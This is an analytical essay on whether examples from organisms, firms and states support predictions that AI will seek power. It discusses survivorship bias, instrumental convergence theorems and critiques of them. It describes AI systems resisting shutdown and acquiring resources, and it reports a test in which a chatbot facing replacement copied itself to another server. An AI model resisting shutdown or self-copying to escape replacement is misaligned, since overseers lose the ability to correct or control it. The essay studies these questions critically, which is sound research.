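# Do powerful organisms, firms and states show that AI systems will seek power? Survivorship and selection effects in the evidence

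## What vanished failures do to the argument from powerful organisms, firms and states

In the study of AI risk, power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, influence or continued existence beyond what the immediate task needs. Researchers have long disputed whether advanced AI systems will behave this way. The question matters because a system that gathers resources and resists being switched off could end up in conflict with the people who built it. The most capable systems do not exist yet, so writers look for evidence in existing things that have been successful. Trees and ants take ground from their neighbours, large companies buy their rivals, and states arm themselves and annex territory. Because these things have so little else in common, their shared habit of gathering power can look like a fact about capable agents of every kind.

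However, most organisms, firms and states that ever existed have vanished, and they rarely appear among the examples. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions about a whole population from the members that lasted. Abraham Wald, a statistician with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, addressed a wartime case in 1943. His memoranda gave a method for using the hits on returning aircraft to estimate how likely a hit on each part was to bring an aircraft down. The memoranda consist of mathematics and worked examples, and the popular scene in which Wald tells officers to put armour where the returning aircraft have no holes comes from later retellings.

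People also notice and cite large, powerful survivors far more often than small ones, an effect this report calls the prominence filter. Historians have written many books about the East India Company, but they rarely write one about a bakery that lasted as long. Together, the two filters hide the base rate, which is how common the trait in question was among all entities that ever existed, including those that failed.

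### The argument in four steps

In its standard form the argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful organisms, firms and states seek power.
2. They differ in almost everything else: what they consist of, how long they last, how they make decisions, and what (if anything) they aim at.
3. So capable agents in general seek power.
4. So advanced AI systems, being capable agents, will seek power.

Step 1 is close to true by construction, because a list of powerful things is selected for holding power, and most things that hold a great deal of power acquired or kept it somehow. A list of things selected for their capabilities would be more informative, since some of them might have gathered very little power.

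Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from step 2. It uses what John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, which holds that if several cases share an outcome and differ in every circumstance but one, that circumstance is probably the cause. An oak, a bank and an empire differ in nearly every respect, so capability, the one thing they seem to share, looks like the cause of their power-seeking. But they also share a history of outlasting many competitors and becoming conspicuous enough to come to mind as examples. Selection is a process in which some variants persist or are copied more than others because of their traits, whether or not anything intends it. It could leave power-seekers as the survivors in all three populations even if none of them ever reasoned about means and ends.

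The last step applies the conclusion to AI systems, which have a different history. Developers train AI models, often with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that behaviour scored highly becomes more likely. The models did not have to outlast rivals for food or customers. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, credits an objection based on this difference to the AI researchers Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun. They argue that because AI systems are not products of natural selection, there are no grounds to expect them to have human-like drives for dominance, and that attributing such drives to them is projecting biology onto machines.

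One reply is that selection acts on AI systems too, in which case the kind of selection matters. In domesticated selection, humans control which variants reproduce, as when a laboratory keeps one version of a model and deletes the rest. In feral selection, the variants reproduce on their own, as a program would if it copied itself from server to server. The other reply, which *The Selfish Machine* mentions but leaves aside, is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The theoretical case for that thesis does not rely on examples of powerful organisms, firms or states.

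### Who uses the examples, and how much rests on them

The work that made power-seeking a central worry relies on organisms, firms and states much less than one might expect. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) describes "drives" in advanced AI, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Its leading example is an imaginary chess-playing robot that picks its actions for their effect on future games. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines.

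Omohundro treats evolution and markets as pressures that push agents to pursue their goals consistently. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting fuel. Competing species and competing traders find and exploit weaknesses like this in one another, which favours agents that are more consistent. Omohundro argues that competition corrects only the mistakes that some rival is currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI system would examine itself for every possible weakness.

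Omohundro uses evolution and commerce to explain where rational behaviour comes from. He does not treat species and traders as a sample to generalise from, and his argument about the chess robot would be no stronger or weaker without them. The closest his talk comes to arguing from cases is an aside that human self-improvement is an $8 billion industry.

*The Superintelligent Will*, a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the usual definition of instrumental convergence, which is that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. A forecaster can look at the goal its designers successfully built in, at the human whose brain it copies, or, if neither is known, at what would be useful for almost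 any goal. He does not list induction from powerful organisms or institutions. He also distinguishes evolved minds from artificial ones. He would not be surprised if an evolved alien had motives to do with food, injury, predators and offspring, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

Bostrom observes that people collect far more resources than they need, and that much of the surplus serves social ends such as status, mates and influence. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no society to compete in would therefore stop at some modest level, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to the service of almost any goal. But this reply depends on the human record being a poor guide to artificial minds, so it cannot support anyone who treats the same record as a good guide when it points towards danger.

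Of the three, Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), has the most explicit structure. It divides the case for catastrophe into premises and assigns a probability to each. In outline, the premises run from the feasibility of highly capable systems, through misaligned systems that seek power, to power-seeking on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith expects such systems to seek power because power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). This is a claim about what power is, so counting fallen empires could neither establish nor refute it.

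Later academic work has taken the argument in the same form. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) described the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom as "purely philosophical" up to that point, and added a mathematical model of an agent allocating resources among regions, which used no historical data. Critics accept these terms too. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, presents the argument as a claim about agents with a wide variety of goals, and his objections concern the theorems. Direct observation of AI systems provided little evidence at first. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong conceptual support for power-seeking but, at that date, no public empirical example of misaligned power-seeking in an AI system.

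The historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke at the Davos meeting in January 2026, in a session published as the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, he told the audience that four billion years of evolution had shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He also claimed that the last four years had shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive.

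Harari's argument here depends on a premise about the history of life. Without it, he has only his claim about the recent conduct of AI agents, which the Quanta essay disputes. The premise is very broad. It covers anything that wants to survive, but the part of evolution's record that people know best is living species, which all belong to lineages that have not yet died out. It also attributes wanting and learning to organisms in general, though many of them do neither in any ordinary sense.

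The same essay quotes two further arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reasons from goals alone that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve what people asked of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies with the observed case of somebody who goes to fetch a cup of coffee and does not begin by accumulating all the resources in the world. Following the writer Ted Chiang, she adds that it is big corporations that pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and that people have modelled their fears about AI on them.

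Mitchell's coffee-fetcher is a good counterexample to the claim that every capable agent takes whatever it can. As a forecast about AI, it has the same weakness as step 4, because people also have an evolutionary history that trained systems lack.

The survivorship objection therefore has limited scope. It applies to Harari's sentence and the many informal arguments like it. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith could remove every example of an organism, firm or state, and their arguments would be less vivid but keep all their premises. The objection applies to their work only when someone cites examples from nature and history to confirm the theory's prediction of power-seeking. How much the examples confirm it depends on how the list of examples came about.

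### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose that most companies more than a century old hold large cash reserves. This would show only that large reserves are common among surviving companies. A business writer might also claim that the reserves caused the companies to survive, and that the companies built them up in order to survive. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

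Cash reserves may have kept the old companies alive through recessions. But an old company has also had more time to accumulate cash, so age may explain the reserves instead. Or a profitable product may explain both the reserves and the survival. Separating these possibilities requires comparing the old companies with ones that closed, and accounting for other differences between the two groups.

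Even when cash reserves saved a company, that doesn't show why anyone built them up. The finance director may have reasoned that cash would see the firm through a bad year. That would be instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because one represents it as a means to a goal. But she may just as well have copied her predecessor, obeyed a regulator, or liked the look of a large balance.

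Appetite and instrumental reasoning can each occur without the other. Bostrom remarks that nobody would normally say a person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, although filing one averts trouble for people with all sorts of aims. He also notes that agents with human-like motivation often seem to value their own survival for its own sake. For example, a person may run from a fire without having worked out that being alive is useful.

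Forecasts about AI depend heavily on these differences. If the evidence shows merely that a trait is common among survivors, it supports a prediction about the next survivor of the same filter, but not about a system that never passed through that filter. Evidence that the trait caused survival supports broader predictions, since similar traits should spread wherever similar selection acts, but the forecaster then has to show that such selection acts on AI systems. Evidence that agents chose power because they saw its usefulness applies most widely, because a trained system that also sees this, and has goals that power would serve, might make the same choice without having survived any such selection.

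Some people think powerful organisms, firms and states seek power because of their goals, while others think selection explains it. A third group focuses less on the past and expects selection to act on AI in the future.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The example below uses invented numbers to calculate how far the two filters can mislead.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entities seek power and 900 do not. If 30% of the seekers and 10% of the others survive, 30 seekers and 90 others remain, so seekers make up 25% of the survivors. If 50% of the surviving seekers then become prominent, against 2% of the other survivors, the prominent group contains 15 seekers and, on average, 1.8 others. Seekers are about 89% of this group but only 10% of the original population. An observer who knows only the prominent cases would conclude that nearly all entities seek power.

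In this first version, power-seeking goes along with survival. But if the seekers' survival rate falls to 5% and nothing else changes, 5 seekers survive alongside the same 90 others. Of these, 2.5 seekers and 1.8 others become prominent. Seekers still make up about 58% of the prominent cases, even though they survive only half as often as the others.

In both versions, the odds of finding a seeker among the prominent equal the odds in the whole population times the ratio of the survival rates times the ratio of the prominence rates. That gives 1/9 × 3 × 25, or about 8.3 to 1, in the first version and 1/9 × 0.5 × 25, or about 1.4 to 1, in the second. The prominence ratio of 25 far outweighs the difference in survival.

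In the next version, 80% of all entities seek power, and the survival and prominence rates are the same as in the first. Of the 800 seekers, 240 survive and 120 become prominent. Of the 200 others, 20 survive and an average of 0.4 become prominent. The table gives the seekers' share at each stage.

| Share of power-seekers (invented figures) | 10% seek power; seekers survive three times as often | 10% seek power; seekers survive half as often | 80% seek power; seekers survive three times as often |
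|---|---|---|---|
| All entities | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Survivors | 25% | 5.3% | 92.3% |
| Prominent survivors | 89.3% | 58.1% | 99.7% |
| Vanished entities | 8.0% | 10.5% | 75.7% |

Suppose an observer wants to know whether power-seeking is rare or common, and compares a world where 10% of entities seek power with one where 80% do, with the same survival and prominence rates in both. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio of its probabilities in the two worlds. An entity drawn at random from the whole population, failures included, is eight times as likely to seek power in the 80% world. A prominent entity has a 99.7% chance of seeking power in the 80% world and an 89.3% chance in the 10% world, a ratio of only about 1.12. An observer who starts at even odds would be 89% confident in the 80% world after finding that a randomly drawn entity seeks power, but only 53% confident after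 finding that a prominent one does.

More cases strengthen the evidence, but slowly. Twenty prominent power-seekers give a combined factor of about 9 if they are independent, roughly what one randomly drawn case gives. States that copied their armies and tax offices from one another are hardly independent, and neither are species that inherited a habit from a common ancestor.

A prominent entity that does not seek power, on the other hand, would be very informative. Finding one is about 32 times as probable in the 10% world as in the 80% world, which is enough to cancel the evidence from more than thirty prominent entities that do seek power. Confirming examples are therefore the less useful kind of evidence to collect.

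The result depends on strong filters. If prominence played no part and the observer saw a fair sample of survivors, observing one seeker would favour the 80% world by a factor of about 3.7. With no filter, the factor returns to 8. A defender of the examples can reply that real filters are weaker than the invented ones, and that organisms, firms and states are stronger evidence than this arithmetic suggests. That may be true for some populations, but only data about the failures could show whether it is.

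Filtered examples still show that power-seeking is possible, and that some very different things have gained by it or at least survived it. But they cannot show how often this happens, and step 3 depends on that frequency.

### Three tests for the evidence

The following tests are this reference's own, and no author named above proposes them as a set. Each addresses a different gap in the argument.

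Comparing survivors with failures can show whether the entities that vanished sought power less than those that lasted. A sound comparison selects the entities before their outcomes are known. For example, a researcher could list every firm founded in a given year, record which of them bought up rivals, and only then check which closed. The bottom row of the table gives this comparison for the invented populations. Where seekers survive three times as often as others, they are 25% of the survivors and 8% of the vanished. Where they survive half as often, they are 5.3% of the survivors and 10.5% of the vanished. Seekers are the majority of prominent cases in both populations, so the prominent cases alone would not reveal this reversal. The comparison is hard to make in practice because failures leave thin records, a problem the organisation theorist Jerker Denrell calls the undersampling of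 failure. Any difference between the two groups still needs checking, as the cash reserves did, in case some other trait accounts for it.

The test of response to changed payoffs is whether power-seeking stops or changes when it no longer serves the entity's goal, or when selection no longer favours it. An agent that gathers resources as a means to a goal has a reason to stop once they no longer help, whereas a disposition produced by selection may persist for generations after the conditions that favoured it have gone.

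The test can mislead, because selection can produce both a behaviour and the switch away from it when it stops being useful. One of Bostrom's footnotes gives an example. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. It gives up some of its capacity to process information just when that capacity stops being useful, but it need not have reasoned about this. The informative changes are therefore those that neither the entity nor its ancestors have met before. For a trained model, that means payoffs unlike those in its training.

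A record of reasons is direct evidence, such as documents or a model's stated reasoning, that the agent chose power as a means. Minutes of a board meeting held before an acquisition are better evidence than the chairman's memoirs. For AI systems, the equivalent is the text a model produces while it works out what to do, and the model's instructions matter as much as its answer. The Quanta essay describes an experiment in which a chatbot facing replacement copied itself to another server. Apollo Research, the organisation that ran the test, had told it to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. A reason stated after such an instruction may well reflect genuine means-end reasoning, but it is poor evidence that the model would have sought power without the instruction.

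## The case that power-seeking follows from pursuing goals

Some people explain power-seeking by an agent's goals and consider its ancestry irrelevant. They argue that an agent that is good at finding ways to achieve its goals will find that resources and survival help with nearly all of them. Evolution may have given animals similar habits more slowly, but an agent that can work out the advantage for itself does not need to have evolved them. If this is right, LeCun and Zador's observation that AI systems did not evolve is true but does not settle whether they will seek power.

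Omohundro argues that even a system with a harmless goal benefits from modelling its own operation and improving it. He says a self-improving system will then clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Omohundro expects almost all such systems to protect that function from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He allows that some exceptional systems would want to change their own utility functions.

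Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He uses instrumental convergence to predict some of what an agent will do despite this. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent will often be able to advance it later, which gives it a reason now to make sure it still exists then, even if it has no built-in wish to live. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise such reasons, so Bostrom thinks this way of predicting becomes more useful as agents become more capable.

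His account also implies that the reason to survive sometimes disappears. Software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one running copy, because another copy with the same goal can carry on. The test of response to changed payoffs can therefore check whether a system still resists deletion when it knows that a trustworthy duplicate will finish its work. If it does, instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation of the resistance, and a trained or inherited attachment to its own continuation is a better one.

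The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Tarsney cites, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent for coffee has a reason to keep people away from its off switch even if its designers gave it no interest in survival. But this shows less than people sometimes take it to show, because staying on until the coffee arrives is part of the errand, and power-seeking here means going beyond what the task needs. The robot has a reason to go further if its goal has no natural end, such as keeping the household in coffee forever, or if it tries to make delivery as close to certain as it can. Melanie Mitchell's coffee-fetching robot meets neither condition, because its errand ends and it needs only ordinary odds of success.

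### A choice with four end states

A simple example shows the core of the formal argument. An agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might model them by drawing each end state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. The highest reward is then equally likely to fall on any of the four end states. Three of them require staying on, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on left 99 end states open, the probability would be 99/100.

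The result does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of these orders and on one of the other end states in 18, so three quarters of the orders favour staying on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this idea in the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad (2026) sets out their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight. A state's power is roughly the reward an optimal agent starting there could expect, averaged over the reward functions it might have. In the four-state case, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent averages 0.5, while an agent that stays on and picks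 the best of its three end states averages 0.75.

Turner and colleagues proved that one state has at least as much power as a second, under most rearrangements of the rewards, if the futures open from the first include a relabelled copy of the futures open from the second. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour the first state as favour the second. They also proved that moving towards the larger of two sets of options tends to be optimal in the same sense, provided the agent has no other way to reach either set.

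In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent chooses between two rooms and permanent shutdown. The right-hand room contains two states that the agent can stay in or move between. The left-hand room has a state that the agent can return to but cannot stay in. Going right therefore tends to be better than going left, and both tend to be better than shutdown, which the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude from results of this kind that optimal agents will tend to avoid being switched off. They also conjecture, without proving it, that agents who care about the distant future almost as much as the present will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

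The earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares deals directly with resources, which can only widen an agent's choice of actions, so having more never hurts. If the agent does not care what happens in some region of its universe, it will prefer to strip that region of resources when doing so yields at least as much as it uses and helps elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region will still strip it if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. The model also predicts trade and cooperation, but only while these bring in more than taking the resources by force.

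Nothing in either model reproduces, goes bankrupt or dies out, so neither natural selection nor survivorship can have produced the results. The argument from rearrangements instead assumes symmetry, counting every assignment of rewards to end states equally. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but facts about how an agent came to be can replace it. Suppose that training makes shutdown the top-ranked end state in 90% of systems and leaves the rest with random rewards. Staying on is then best for three quarters of the remaining 10%, or only 7.5% of all systems.

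### Usefulness as a common cause

A defender of this position can fully accept the survivorship objection about filtered samples, since the models above use no samples. They can also make the more ambitious reply that selection and goals are not competing explanations.

Selection may well have favoured those that accumulate resources, but if so, it did because resources are useful. Stored food carries an animal through the winter, and cash carries a company through a recession. On this view, a planner who has never faced selection builds up stores for the same reason. The usefulness of resources would therefore explain both why old companies hold reserves and why a new finance director, thinking the matter through, would decide to hold some.

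The reply is a good one when the behaviour that helps an agent survive also serves its goal, but sometimes the two differ. Selection preserves whatever helps an entity last or multiply. Imagine a charity that spends its whole endowment on eradicating a disease, succeeds, and closes. It fully achieved its goal, but a list of long-lived institutions would leave it out and include a rival that hoarded its endowment. Selection among such charities would favour accumulation even though accumulation did not serve the goal, and a new charity that cared only about the disease would have no reason to copy the survivor.

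The common-cause reply also depends on power-seekers having outlasted the others. In one of the invented populations described earlier, most prominent cases were power-seekers even though power-seekers were less likely to survive, so their prominence could not be explained by power helping them survive. The comparison with failures addresses whether real organisms, firms and states resemble that population.

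Even where the reply succeeds, the examples are evidence only that resources and influence are useful in a competitive world. Critics of the argument mostly accept that power is useful, but they dispute whether an AI system would seek it for that reason and how far it would go.

### Long tasks and wanting

An advantage leads an agent to act only if the agent is pursuing something. Nate Soares, a co-author of the resource model, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (posted as So8res, 2023) that competence at long tasks comes with pursuing goals. AI systems at the time did badly at work such as novel large-scale engineering and showed little behaviour that resembled desire, which Soares thinks are more or less the same fact.

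Soares reasons that no plan for a long project survives unchanged, because the world is large and full of surprises. A system that drifted towards a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish. To succeed, a system has to notice obstacles, get round them and return to the same target each time. He says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Wanting in this sense implies nothing about feelings. For example, people might begin to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

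Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may steer towards a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their environment pursuing these things led to reproductive success. Their descendants still wanted the same things but invented birth control. A trained system might similarly end up with several aims that merely correlated with good performance in training, and it would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to them.

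Soares uses an evolutionary example, but his argument would apply to any process that produced competence at long tasks, including training in which nothing has to survive. That makes it an important supplement to Omohundro and Bostrom, who describe what agents with goals would do but say less about how training would produce such agents.

The difficulty is that the behaviourist sense of wanting is so broad. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, yet it does nothing if the opponent picks up the board. Soares counts this as a limited case of wanting, different in degree from fuller cases. But a forecast of power-seeking depends on how large that difference is. A language model that someone consults after each setback can keep a project on course for months, and it will steer just as persistently towards something else if the request changes. It meets the definition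 without having any stake in whether it keeps running. To predict that a system will resist shutdown, Soares needs it to have wants that outlast the instruction and extend beyond the task. Success at long tasks does not by itself show that a system has such wants, but experiments can check for them in current models.

### How far usefulness predicts behaviour

Tarsney gives the most careful defence of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and he also identifies its limits. He models an agent facing a tree of choices and chance events. Each option gives the agent access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and the larger the set, the more powerful the agent's position. He asks what an agent with randomly generated preferences would choose. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the random process favours no outcome in advance,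 excludes no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything.

If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The choice is not certain, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available under both options. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that lottery by staying alive and doing nothing.

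Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For these choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will prefer, given only his minimal assumptions. The proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With ten outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely, while a second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, does better by ruling out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, does better with the second option, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. An observer therefore has to know something about an agent's goals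 to predict its choice.

Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim contains some truth but may have limited predictive use. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, he thinks the claim may be little help in predicting what agents will do.

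This exception matters for the examples from nature and history because organisms, firms and states have nearly always existed among rivals, with no realistic prospect of controlling everything. Tarsney expects the theory to predict least in those conditions, and the record contains almost nothing about the conditions in which he expects it to predict most. Adding the missing failures to the record would not fill that gap.

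Tarsney leaves to later work the question of how often agents would seek power when doing so lowers their reward, but it can be calculated for the four-state case. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting shutdown reduces the agent's reward by *c*, the probability that resisting is still worthwhile is 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4. This is about 50% when *c* is 0.25 and about 27% when *c* is 0.5. As the number of end states open to a surviving agent grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 − *c*, so when *c* is 0.5 it never exceeds one half, however many options the agent would gain.

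Other philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to examine agents whose desires are randomly selected. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that such agents would lean towards keeping their options open, retaining their present aims and leaving less to chance. None of these tendencies amounts to seeking control over people. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

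In a 2026 paper, Thorstad identifies a gap between the premise and the conclusion of Bostrom's definition. The premise, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things help with a wide range of goals. The conclusion, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

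He argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish this stronger claim, and mainly supports the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown, which becomes a catastrophic problem once an agent already has goals that threaten humanity. He also questions the counting of states. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. In the four-state case, splitting shutdown into 97 kinds of sleep reduces the probability that staying on is best from 3/4 to 3/100.

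A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the kinds of sleep are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this response plausible, but it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Defenders can still say that a running system's possible futures differ in ways that matter, unlike the kinds of sleep. But to say which differences matter, they need some information about the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without it.

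Thorstad objects to the rearrangements as well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, the probability that a trained system has some set of values depends on its training and its capacity to learn, and little on the number of conceivable alternatives.

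Thorstad (2024) makes the related point that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model takes as given the weight its agent puts on each region. The agent strips resources from the region where humans live if it gives that region a low weight. By the same mathematics, it would move resources into the region if designers set a high weight on it.

These objections seriously weaken any argument that derives catastrophic power-seeking from ignorance about goals. They do not show that training will produce safe goals, and Thorstad's evidence on that point is more limited. Using a scenario from Russell, he asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model can state the objection to such a plan,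 but it is little evidence of what a system would do under pressure in the middle of a long task.

Thorstad also discusses an agent trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He notes that the system was very simple, and he expects more capable ones trained on broader data to make fewer such mistakes. Still, the agent gathered more resources than its task needed, although it had not had to survive anything and apparently did not reason about what the keys were for. If training instils a tendency to gather resources, the objections to the theorems would not apply to it, because the tendency does not depend on the agent seeing that resources are useful.

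### The argument without organisms, firms and states

The argument that power-seeking follows from pursuing goals does not depend on evidence from organisms, firms or states. A system will seek power if it has goals that extend beyond its immediate task, if it recognises that resources or continued operation would serve them, and if neither the costs nor its other values outweigh the advantage. This argument applies as directly to trained systems as to evolved ones, and it gives particular reason for concern about a system that could expect to gain nearly complete control.

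Whether the conditions hold depends on how developers train a system and what situation they put it in. Removing the examples does not settle this, and it also removes evidence that critics use, because Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank and Mitchell's coffee-fetcher are both observations about evolved human beings. Without such cases, neither side can use existing agents to estimate how often a capable agent with several goals would decide that more power was worth having despite real drawbacks.

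## The case that selection explains the pattern

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen compared two explanations of why a mouse runs when it sees a cat. The first, which he took from St Augustine, is that the mouse perceives that the cat is its enemy. The second is Darwinist and does not require asking what the mouse thinks, because species that could not cope with their enemies have died out and only those that cope remain.

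Van Fraassen used the mouse to argue that the success of current scientific theories should surprise nobody, because theories compete and only the successful ones survive. He was answering opponents who held that this success would be a miracle unless the theories were roughly true. The same reasoning applies to power. If states without armies mostly lost their territory to states with them, most of the remaining states would have armies, even if no ruler had ever understood the purpose of an army.

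Selection can explain more cases than goals can. An oak shades out the saplings beneath it without having any beliefs about light, so an account of power-seeking based on instrumental reasoning needs a second explanation for trees. Selection could account for trees, firms and states alike. But that does not prove selection is the cause in every case. Finance ministers do reason about power, and both reasoning and selection may explain why a state is armed.

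The philosopher Philip Kitcher thought van Fraassen's Darwinism was shallow. Biologists do ask why the mouse runs, and their answer includes the eyes, nerves and fear that mice inherited from ancestors that escaped. The mouse runs because it is afraid, and mice feel fear because fearless mice left fewer descendants, so Augustine and the Darwinist can both be right.

The kind of mechanism that selection produced matters for forecasts about AI. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) borrows the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism that rejects harmful options before natural selection can act. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. If human ambition is a specialised mechanism of this kind, a system without it has no particular reason to be ambitious. But if people seek power because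 they can reason generally about what would help them, a trained system with the same ability might seek power too.

### Reasons that nobody has in mind

A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest and then gets all the food its foster parents bring. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the reason for behaviour like this a free-floating rationale. It is a good reason, and a biologist can state it, but neither the chick nor anyone else ever had to think of it. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the similar case of a moth whose wing markings deceive predators. The moth doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but in Boudry's view the deception still serves an interest, because the number of future copies of the moth's genes depends on whether it works.

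Institutions can have free-floating rationales too. A city might maintain its walls out of civic pride and outlast its neighbours because of the walls.

Dennett's idea shows that an agent can gather resources exactly as instrumental convergence predicts without reasoning about means. A writer who explains how power helps an organism has therefore found a rationale, but still needs a record of the organism's reasons to show that it chose power as a means. The distinction also affects behavior, because a cuckoo chick that understood why it was clearing the nest would stop if food became unlimited, whereas a real chick would carry on.

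### What a filter explains about one member of a group

The philosopher Elliott Sober described a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any one child can, which depends on that child's parents and teachers. If one of the children had been unable to read, the test would have kept that child out without teaching them to read.

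Sober thought that natural selection works like the test. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, defends Sober's thesis that selection cannot, even in principle, explain why an individual organism has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones. Helgeson argues that the philosopher Bence Nanay's criticism of Sober does not address this claim.

Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. By making one trait common, it changes which further traits are likely to arise. Suppose an eye needs two mutations, A and then B, and B occurs in one birth in a million. Suppose also that the population produces a million offspring in each generation. If only one of them carries A, an offspring with both mutations appears about once in a million generations. If selection first spreads A through the whole population, one appears about once per generation.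 Selection among the ancestors therefore helps explain why a later animal has an eye.

Part of the disagreement is about identity. If an animal could not have had different parents, then selection among its ancestors determined whether that animal would exist, and there was never a version of it with other traits. This is why Helgeson's phrase "the very same individual" matters. But forecasters rarely need to settle this, because they want to know what produces a trait, and Neander identifies part of the answer that the entrance test leaves out.

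On Sober's view, market selection may explain why lists of large companies contain many that have bought most of their rivals, but any one company's purchases have to be explained by its own history, including its directors and lenders. The fact that a company survived therefore doesn't show that its directors did not seek power deliberately. We also can't infer from such a company that capable agents usually behave this way, because selection explains why it came to mind and a more modest company did not.

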